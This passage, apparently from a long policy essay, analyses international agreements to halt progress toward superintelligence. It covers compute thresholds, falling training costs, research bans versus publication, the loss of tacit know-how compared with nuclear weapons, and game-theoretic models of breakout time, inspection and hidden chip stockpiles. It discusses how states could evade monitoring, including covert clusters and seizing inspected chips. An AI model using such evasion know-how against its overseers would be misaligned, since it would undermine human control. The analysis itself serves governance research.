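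The gaps between developers are correspondingly short. On Epoch's 2025 scale, the ten best models lay within 0.2 units of one another and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so the ten were within about four months of one another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next developer would take a couple of years. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so the best models anyone can download probably lag the best closed ones by roughly six months too.

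### A treaty line that the price falls through

A paper by Scher and his co-authors at MIRI contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

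The limits are low by current standards. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because the same compute will produce more capable models later. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 4.2 years would match a run of 10^26 FLOP today, about the scale of the largest so far.

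A dangerous ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take only 10^22, too little to be noticed, after ln 100 / ln g years. The table also shows how long the training would take on sixteen H100s after one year of progress, assuming each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second. The cost is calculated from a rental price of $2.50 an hour today and hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 each year.

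| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the ability needs only 10^22 FLOP | Cost of the run by then | Time on 16 H100s after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | $1,700 | 8 months |
| 6 times | 2.6 | $2,900 | 4 months |
| 16 times | 1.7 | $4,000 | 6 weeks |
| 60 times | 1.1 | $4,700 | 12 days |

Today the same run would cost around $700,000. Every government could pay that, as could most large companies and many universities, perhaps several hundred thousand organisations in all, along with many rich individuals. By the time the ability crosses the line, the run costs less than a used car, whichever rate is right, and hundreds of millions of people could afford it. Far fewer would know how to do it. Probably tens of thousands of people could carry out a serious training run today, and once the line is crossed, skill rather than money or hardware limits who can do so.

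The last column shows a weakness that appears sooner. The 10^22 line is a legal limit, and on a cluster that nobody monitors only patience enforces it. Sixteen H100s running for a year get through about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A determined cheat with a permitted number of chips is therefore already within a factor of two of the banned level, and needs about eight months of progress at the slowest rate in the table to close the gap. The members can of course lower the thresholds, and the treaty lets them. But they would then have to find and watch ever smaller clusters, and as Barnett says, the approach becomes infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough. (What growing compute does to the time available for catching a cheat is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

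### Ban the research, or publish it

MIRI proposes slowing the fall in cost by restricting the research that drives it. Its draft treaty would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Barnett, also at MIRI, thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

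He admits that this would be hard to police. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to take part. A government that won't let foreign inspectors into its military data centres probably wouldn't let them into its classified research either, and its rivals would then suspect a secret programme even if there wasn't one. His best reason for hope is that few people can currently advance the frontier, so others would probably notice if a state secretly recruited them.

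That advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that AI gradually takes over, with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations. The plausible inputs vary so widely that this is hardly a forecast, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments require. But a ban aimed at a few thousand scientists does little about an AI system that can do research on a modest cluster, which is why the draft treaty aims to halt development before anyone builds such a system.

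The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, proposed nearly the opposite in July 2026. Its Plan A is also a deal between the United States and China, but it would make all AI research public. Everyone could see the same training code, designs and experimental results as a company's own researchers, and the parties could agree to ban anything they disliked. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers. Progress would come mainly from more compute in large monitored data centres, where governments can regulate it.

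Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose author works at METR, makes the best case for making everything public. When METR assessed the risks at several AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. If everything were public, outsiders could find risks they hadn't thought to ask about, and rival companies' engineers would have both the skill and the motive to report violations. Publication would also weaken the incentive to race for better methods, because no company could keep them to itself.

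The newsletter concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States much of its lead over China. A more serious objection is that published methods cannot be recalled. Anyone outside the agreement or with a hidden cluster could read them. Some of the methods might also make open-weight models that people have already downloaded more capable than anyone intended to release. It is also doubtful that openness slows research much. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the field sped up.

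If most efficiency gains require scale, publishing them gives little to someone with sixteen chips, and the AI Futures Project's plan looks much safer. Whether most gains do require scale is probably the main factual question between the two camps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a need for scale as a real possibility, since in an extreme version of its model ability stops growing soon after compute does. But it also suggests that under a lasting compute limit, researchers would turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academics with small budgets already do. The limit would then push talented people towards discoveries that undermine it. If they published those too, the limit might not last long, so MIRI's ban looks necessary for a long halt, even though nobody knows how to verify it. For a slowdown of only a few years, the gains from openness seem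 to outweigh this risk.

### Whether there is a floor

Rates like these cannot continue forever. Even at 3 times a year, a decade of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 59,000, and sixteen H100s could train the dangerous ability in our example in about 18 minutes. If nobody could produce a dangerous system below some minimum amount of compute, the access effect would stop there, and a treaty that controlled that much compute could in principle last permanently.

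Estimates of the minimum computation needed for training usually start from the human brain. Many estimates put the brain's processing between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, with 10^15 a common middle figure. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so on the middle figure a person reaches adult ability after roughly 10^24 operations, which is also the level at which MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training. The range of brain estimates gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26.

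This is evidence that 10^24 operations can be enough, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail. Learning from scratch might take more, because the estimate leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain people are born with. However, a newcomer can start from downloaded weights or train on a stronger model's output, and computers don't share the limits on energy and size under which brains evolved. An attacker may also need only a narrow skill. Training AlphaFold to predict protein structures took about 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the monitored threshold.

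A floor on the compute needed to train dangerous AI would help only if it were high. If it were 10^26 FLOP, someone secretly training on sixteen H100s would need about two centuries, and controlling large data centres might be enough for a very long time. If it were 10^24 FLOP, they would need about two years, and hardware would keep getting cheaper even after algorithms stopped improving.

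## Whether AI know-how can be forgotten

Once a dangerous training run costs less than a used car, skill becomes the main limit on who can carry one out. People who stop practising a craft get worse at it, and if they die without training successors, there may be nobody left who can do it. If AI know-how faded like this, a long halt would get easier to maintain over time, even as training runs got cheaper.

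*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) disputes the claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Most people assume this of any dangerous technology, and nuclear weapons are the example they most often cite as proof.

### Why a bomb is hard to copy

Their argument depends on a distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice and from people who already have it. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from written instructions, for example. Nuclear physics is in textbooks and will survive anything short of social collapse, but designing and building a bomb also takes tacit skill. If nobody did that work for about two generations, people could make bombs again only by reinventing them.

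The article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicists expected the bomb to be easy to build once they had the plutonium or uranium. The first plan was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

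MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, designers had computer models of up to a million lines of code, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of a test's actual explosive power. They relied on judgement to decide when to trust the model. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One experienced designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. The United States had only about fifty to seventy experienced designers in the late 1980s, and at most eighty in the 1970s.

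Countries that tried to copy a working bomb also had trouble. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support and still took four years to build one, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory, yet Britain needed five years and ended up with a different design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and then spent several years mastering the implosion, in which explosives squeeze the core.

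These durations are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, a huge industrial task. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their judgement, although MacKenzie and Spinardi found that colleagues who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment that points the other way. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they only had to produce a design, and most of the trouble in the other cases came in making the bomb.

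MacKenzie and Spinardi heavily qualify their thesis. Anyone rebuilding a bomb would know that it can be done, and civilian reactors and the ordinary explosives industry would keep related skills alive. A crude device might need much less skill, and in a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they concede that South Africa took such short cuts to some extent. This leaves the modest claim that lost skill slows a rebuilding effort and gives others more time to notice it.

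### What it cost to relearn

The best-known case of a weapons programme losing know-how involves Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead, which American submarines carry on Trident missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s, kept few records of the process, and demolished the plant in the 1990s, according to domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009). When the warheads needed refurbishing, the government had to build a new plant in Tennessee. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* reports that the government also looked for a substitute material but found none.

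In *Nuclear Weapons*, GAO, Congress's auditor, put the cost of solving the Fogbank problems at $69 million. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. Vartabedian's *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that the first batch for the Navy would be about two years late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours arms reductions, replied that the evidence didn't support his conclusions about the health of the American weapons complex.

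That reply seems fair. The process was lost within two decades but recovered in a year or two, for a sum that any nuclear state could easily afford. The government still had its laboratories and some of the material in old warheads, and it knew that the material worked. Someone starting after two generations without any weapons would have only one of these advantages, the knowledge that it could be done.

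Judgement can fade faster than a manufacturing process. In 1958 the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear tests for three years. Some senior designers left, and several people told MacKenzie and Spinardi that those who remained came to trust their computer models more, even though they had no new tests to check them against. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effect on ageing weapons of the decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) later described the laboratories trying to use simulation to train a new generation to look after weapons that nobody could test.

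### Which parts of AI know-how would fade

AI know-how is spread across papers, computer files, people and factories, which would lose it at very different speeds.

Published papers and code would last about as long as libraries and the internet. Code preserves know-how more completely than a blueprint, because a computer carries out every step in it, including steps the programmer has forgotten. Old programs stop working as chips and software change, so somebody would have to repair them after ten or twenty years, but that is ordinary programming work.

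**Released model weights** don't degrade over time. Experts have to judge whether an aging warhead will still work, but a copy of a weights file is identical to the original, and its owner can use the model without the skill needed to train it. Somebody with a few working chips in 2060 could run a model from 2026 exactly as people run it now. Forgetting can therefore only keep people from building systems more capable than those already released.

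**The craft of large training runs** is AI's closest equivalent to the weapons designers' judgement. Engineers have to choose and mix the data, guess from small experiments how a large run will behave, and decide whether an odd reading halfway through matters. A full-scale run, like a nuclear test, costs too much to repeat often. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the frontier research their treaty would restrict. That may be few enough for inspectors to track, but it is dozens or hundreds of times the peak number of American bomb designers. Many of these people are young, and some would still be working in 2060.

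A reasonable guess is that the finest skills would be lost within three to five years of the last large training run, while general competence would last for a working lifetime. Relearning would probably be quick while experienced people were still around. The leading developers are only months apart, so know-how evidently spreads fast. But they can hire one another's staff, so this doesn't show how long relearning would take if everyone with experience had retired.

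A treaty mild enough for people to accept would also keep some AI skills in use. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would permit medium-sized training runs and explicitly exempt uses such as self-driving cars. The people doing that work would keep learning how to manage data, hardware and failed runs, much as people who work with civilian reactors learn to handle plutonium.

**Chip manufacture** is the part most like Fogbank. Chip designs are stored as files, and software does much of the designing, so designers' know-how might last ten or twenty years without practice. Making the chips requires lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Factory staff then spend a long time adjusting hundreds of steps before most of the chips work. If the plants closed and the teams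 scattered, most of this skill might be gone in a decade or so. Older kinds of lithography are much more widespread, though, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on chips made without extreme ultraviolet light. Losing the best machines would make training a dangerous system much more expensive, but not impossible.

### Destroying the chip industry on purpose

If manufacturing skill fades fastest, governments could try to make it fade. One response to the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes that China, the United States and its allies destroy a large share of existing AI chips, chip factories, advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making them, and break up the teams at the companies involved. The reasoning is that any pause will eventually collapse, and if the industry were intact, the race would resume at full speed. Governments would also find it easier to spot a new chip factory than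 a new algorithm.

Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and the supply chain, and thought a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed to train superintelligence. They chose not to propose it because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI models, and because they are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce it, could stop cheats even while the chips exist. The supporter of dismantling expected little effect outside the AI industry, which is hard to believe, since advanced factories also make the processors in phones and ordinary computers. Destroying the factories would not remove the demand for those processors, so every government would have a respectable reason to rebuild. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that irreversible disarmament means "unmaking" a whole system, including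 its institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, thinks that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as his own plan or better, but he objects that a government could secretly keep, say, 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, those chips would give it little advantage because the monitored projects would have far more, but in a world that had destroyed its chips, the secret project would have no competitors. He imagines that by 2040 people are used to living without computers and talks about restarting AI safely are going nowhere, while the hidden team has made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

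The numbers support him. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, roughly thirty times as much as today's largest runs. With methods a hundred times more efficient, a year's run would be equivalent to 3 × 10^29 FLOP at today's efficiency. Forgetting also makes the imbalance worse, because the secret team keeps practising while everyone else loses the skill.

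The cheat's gains would be limited. Chips fail, and nobody would be selling replacements. If 5% failed every year, about 60,000 would be left after ten years. A hidden data centre of that size would also use more than 100 megawatts, which might stand out more in a country that had shut down its other data centres. Kokotajlo himself doesn't think either plan is obviously better. Dismantling would work best against newcomers, who would have to recreate an industry, and worst against a state that hid chips from the start. Its success would depend on an accurate count of the world's chips before the destruction began, as would the success of a treaty that kept the chips under guard.

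### Skill that a file can hold

MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that tacit knowledge is held by people and lost when they die. That was a safe assumption in 1995, when they called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Language models have weakened that barrier because they learn from examples and so can acquire skills that nobody has spelled out. Those skills are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. A beginner whose training run has gone wrong can also describe the problem to a model and get help that once required an experienced colleague.

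The AI companies' own systems already do much of this work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Running a large training project involves more than writing code, but nearly all of it happens on computers, which can record the code, the measurements and the engineers' messages. A model trained on those records could preserve much of the know-how after the engineers had retired.

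Factory skills are less well recorded. For one American warhead, technicians had to judge by eye whether a metal surface was clean enough to bond, because no instrument did it as well. An AI model could learn to make that judgement only if somebody had filmed or measured the work, and anyone it taught would still have to practise. Before 1991 Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed for its nuclear programme, collected the published literature and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons, but progress was slow, partly because it had too few skilled people. An AI tutor might have helped with the design calculations, but it is much less clear that it would have helped with making the castings.

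Whether a halt could erase AI know-how depends on when it starts. If governments act while training still depends on people, the know-how could fade over a few decades as those people retire. If they wait until models can run training projects by themselves, they will also have to delete or lock up those models. Deleting models is much faster than waiting for a generation to retire, but a single hidden copy would restore the know-how at once.

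## Breakout time under an agreement

A halt that leaves the chips and know-how in place leaves each party with a latent capability, meaning it has not built the forbidden system but could do so quickly. A breakout is a secret or open rush to build that system, and arms controllers call the time this takes the breakout time. The other parties are safe only if they learn of a breakout while they can still act usefully. That period, the response window, is usually shorter than the breakout time because a response takes time to carry out.

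### What Iran's year measured

The best-known breakout figure comes from the nuclear deal that Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States and five other powers. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from an estimated two or three months. Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges, the machines that concentrate the fissile part of uranium, from roughly 19,000 to about 6,000, and its stockpile of low-enriched uranium from about ten tonnes to no more than 300 kilograms.

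The breakout figure covered only the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits and ran its known centrifuges at full speed on its known stock. Turning that uranium into a working warhead would have taken months more, at least, so a usable weapon was more than a year away. The figure also did not cover enrichment at a secret plant. To guard against that, inspectors tracked Iran's uranium from the mills onwards and monitored its production of centrifuge parts, much as a treaty on AI might track chips from the factory.

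The limit on the stock of enriched uranium mattered as much as the limit on centrifuges. Enriching natural uranium to 4 or 5% takes more than half the work of making it weapons-grade, so a country with a large, legal stock at that level has already done most of the enrichment needed for a weapon.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about twelve days. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal barely lasted two years.

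Even with full compliance, Iran's breakout time would have fallen below a year once its main obligations expired, between the tenth and fifteenth years of the agreement.

### Whether latency protects or provokes

Being close to a bomb has protected some countries and exposed others to attack. Japan owns tonnes of separated plutonium, and no country has attacked its plants. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 because it feared they would later produce material for bombs.

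The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) counted 31 countries that had gained the ability to make bomb material by 2012, of which only ten went on to build bombs. They found that countries with this ability were less often the targets of military disputes. That doesn't prove the ability kept them safe, since countries that can afford an enrichment plant also tend to have strong armies or allies. In *Influence without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann argues that the ability deters best when a country convincingly stops short of building a bomb, and that a country that seems about to build one is more likely to provoke a preventive attack.

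Latency is probably more provocative in AI than in nuclear weapons. A nuclear threshold state can deter an attacker because a bomb finished a few months after the attack could still be used to retaliate. If the first country to build a far more capable AI could use it to stop everyone else, a similar AI finished a few months later might protect nobody. Each side would then have a stronger reason to act on ambiguous evidence, and the length of the response window would matter more than it did with Iran.

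### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates breakout time for two rival countries that pause AI development. The leader is six months ahead when the pause begins, and its models can already automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, it would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as an illustration.

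The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount a each month, and it also closes a share δ (delta) of the remaining gap by picking up the leader's methods, which economists call diffusion. If the leader stops while the gap is G, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a.

The ratio of what the follower gains from diffusion to what it gains from its own research, at the moment the leader stops, is u. The formula follows because the gap shrinks by a + δG a month, so G + a/δ decays at the rate δ and has to fall from its starting value to a/δ before the gap is zero.

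With u at 3.9 and δ at about 13% a month, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. Before the pause, copying let it keep pace with the leader by moving at 4.9 times the speed of its own research. As the gap closes, it has less to copy and slows towards the speed of its own research. A halted leader therefore has more time than its lead suggests, as long as the follower depends on copying.

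A pause on capability doesn't stop either country from building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme launched a year into the pause does its own research twice as fast as one launched at the start. The gap G stays the same but u halves, so the formula gives about 8 months instead of 12, and about 5 after two years. The full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

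The gap between the two countries' best models would look the same throughout the pause, but an inspection standard that was adequate on the first day would become inadequate. Inspectors who took ten months to detect cheating would catch it in time at the start, when the follower would need twelve months to catch up. If the cheating began a year into the pause, they would report it about six weeks after the follower had caught up.

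### What it costs to deter a cheat

The response window then determines how much inspection the two governments need. In Gan's example, each government chooses whether to pause or advance in secret. Surviving is worth 1 to a country, and controlling what comes afterwards is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

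| What a country gets | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| If it pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| If it advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspection, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both then end up with 1.0, although they could have had 2.5.

Suppose inspectors find a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. Within a window of w months, they find it with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A government that cheats gets 1.0 if it is caught in time, because a race follows, and 3.2 if it is not. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when e^(−mw) × 2.2 is at most 1.5, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ (xi) and uses it to measure how tempting a breakout is. The governments therefore need a monitoring rate of at least ξ/w, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

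Monitoring costs each country 27 × m in the same units. Neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from cooperating, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months with unrounded figures. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause. At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country 1.8 and leave it with 0.7, so both would rather race.

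Deterrence here requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because a cheat who is caught loses so much. If anyone did attempt a breakout, it would still succeed about two times in three. A government that wanted even odds of catching a cheat within the first twelve months would need a detection rate of ln 2/12, or about 0.058 a month, which already exceeds what either country will accept on the first day. The arrangement works against a calculating rival, but gives much less protection against one that overrates its chances or wants control more than its opponents realise.

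### What moves the date

The result of month 18.9 depends on the numbers chosen for the example, and some matter far more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
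| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month head start is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 6-month head start is decisive | never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

The calculation stops at month 31.8, while the pause is still holding, because a breakout begun then or later could not succeed before the scheduled restart at month 36.

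Cheaper monitoring would extend breakout time the most, and governments could start work on it before they agree on anything else. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that near-term research and policy could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises. He thinks that with serious effort, governments could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. He is less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices, such as weapons that carry AI, because of severe political obstacles.

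A pause is worth more if both sides do equal safety research. In Gan's simulation, a three-year pause leaves a 2.3% chance of catastrophe, or 1.6% if the follower does as much safety work as the leader. Cutting the 10% in the example by the same proportion raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each government is willing to pay for more monitoring. The pause then holds until the window has shrunk to 5.44 months.

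Agreements are hardest for near-equal rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader makes up the six-month lag in only 4.4 months, because it doesn't depend on copying. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example, and halving the cost of monitoring would be just enough for that agreement to start. If the two countries have equally capable AI, any secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once, so breakout time can only mean the time needed to build a decisive lead. How long a lead must be to count as decisive is unknown.

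The follower's dependence on copying is also a guess. In the main example, the follower draws 81% of its progress from diffusion, a figure Gan derived from the assumed six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up rather than measured. A treaty between the United States and China could last 18.9 months at that share but only 2.5 months at 41%, so its duration depends heavily on how much Chinese progress comes from watching American companies. People argue far more about the length of the full-speed run to expert-level AI, but doubling it to 36 months only extends the treaty from 18.9 to 19.1 months.

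### Where the calculation could mislead

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values given to survival and control. Using the scenario's own risks changes the answer. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as it does in the simulation, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after about six months, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the governments stop paying almost immediately.

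Being overtaken may also matter less than it does in the game. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader sits idle for the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen models. But it then has nobody to copy and progresses at about 13% of the pace the leader could manage. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches expert-level AI first, at month 39.6. Such a breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a country can use a temporary lead, for instance to sabotage its rival or extract concessions.

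The example also treats inspection purely as a financial expense. Governments often refuse inspectors because of what they might learn about military sites, and that concern could easily outweigh the money. The example leaves out false alarms too. Even in the months when the pause can work, both countries racing remains a stable outcome, because a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Some of the omitted factors would favour agreement, since governments that expect to renew a treaty repeatedly have more to lose by breaking it.

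In simulation, the benefit of a pause depends on whether the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's programme. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race, 27% with a one-year mutual pause and 7% with a two-year pause. If the follower's development continues and carries its own risk, the chance with a two-year pause is 79%. A pause gives time for safety research, but nearly all the value of that time depends on the danger ending once the first country finishes.

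### Chips that nobody declared

Gan assumes that a cheat can draw on its country's whole growing stock of chips. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, would make that difficult. The United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, register their existing chips, move them into data centres that both sides audit, and send all new chips there too. A cheat would then have to rely on hidden chips.

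The project estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. Alexander estimates that searchers would miss 1.5%, just above that range. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips in early 2029, so the project's range is equivalent to between 200,000 and nearly 3 million chips. The covert Chinese project in the scenario has about 500,000.

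*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a hidden programme would have so few chips that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Some readers found that hard to believe, because the pause would begin only about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. The project replies that the open projects would have been using around 100 million chips for research, and that compute drives progress.

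Gan's assumption about research speed allows a rough check. If speed rises with the square root of compute, research with 500,000 chips would be about 14 times slower than with 100 million, so a year's progress would take about 14 years. It would take about 8 years with 1.5 million chips and 6 with 3 million. "More than a decade" therefore holds for the smaller hoards but not the larger ones. This calculation does not include chips wearing out, which would slow the cheat, or methods learned from others, which would help it. Plan A would publish AI research, so the cheat would get the methods that are easy to write down. But the plan also tries to steer companies towards gains that are hard to pass on, such as methods that work only with a great deal of compute.

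These estimates also depend on the assumption that progress needs many chips. An H100 does roughly as many operations per second as the common middle estimate for a human brain. If someone discovered a learning method as efficient as the brain's, 500,000 hidden chips would be ample, and no feasible improvement in counting chips would shrink the hoard to a harmless size.

Finding a hidden hoard of chips later might be easier than preventing it. The project expects that by 2040, better lie detectors and monitoring devices would make both sides very confident that no covert programme existed. Most proposals concentrate on tracing chips through the supply chain, because developers can increasingly train one model across many small, scattered sites, so a covert programme no longer needs a large data centre.

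Breakout time can mean the decade or more a country would need to reach superintelligence, or the twelve months it would need to catch up with a frozen rival. Breaking out with hidden chips would be slow, and would become slower relative to using the monitored chips as the monitored fleet grew. Seizing the monitored chips would be faster, because a government that expelled the inspectors would immediately control every chip on its territory. The longer the treaty had lasted, the more chips there would be.

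The Iranian nuclear deal ended when the United States openly withdrew, although the nuclear limits applied to Iran. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives Plan A's agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk implied by that estimate stayed constant, the agreement would have about a one in four chance of surviving intact for twenty years.

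### Inspecting chips or scrapping them

An agreement that collapses after years of continued compute growth could leave the world in a worse position than before it began. In Gan's simulation, the leader's compute grows 64-fold during the three-year pause. After the restart, the leader makes in 3.6 months the progress that would have taken 18 months without a pause. Critics of Plan A have called the monitored chips "dry tinder" for this reason. The safety research done during the pause would still be useful, but people would have very little time to react to any warning sign that appeared during the restart.

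Plan A would give each country switches that could disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the Americans would build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where each side could destroy the other's without bombing its homeland. If the agreement broke down, both sides would lose the extra compute and return to roughly the stock they started with. In terms of Gan's model, catch-up time would then stay near 12 months instead of shrinking. This depends on the switches working and on leaders being willing to use them during a crisis, when each side would also have a motive to disable the other's switches first.

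Governments could instead stop adding compute. Some sympathetic critics of Plan A would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let research continue, and they think this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. In Gan's model, the follower's own research stops speeding up if compute is constant, so a 12-month window would stay above the 6.89 months the example requires for as long as the other numbers held. But better methods would still make each chip more useful, so in practice a cap on chips slows this acceleration and probably cannot stop it.

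Decommissioning the existing chips would lengthen breakout time further, since an open breakout would have to begin with rebuilding factories. The drawback, which Kokotajlo pointed out, is that a hidden stockpile of chips would have no competitors. Half a million secret chips are half a percent of the research fleet in Plan A's scenario, but would be nearly all the AI compute left in a world that had scrapped the rest.

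The choice between capping compute and letting it grow under inspection therefore depends on whether the agreement is more likely to fail through a secret programme or an open collapse. Iran's history and the 48% estimate both suggest open collapse, which favours a cap. A cap would be the worse choice if the initial count missed several million chips, because the rest of the world would lack the compute to stay ahead of whoever held them.

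## What makes a settlement hold without a higher authority

When the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, no court or police force could make it return. An AI settlement between great powers would have the same weakness. Its members would keep it only if doing so served their interests or a stronger party forced them to.

### Agreements that pay for themselves

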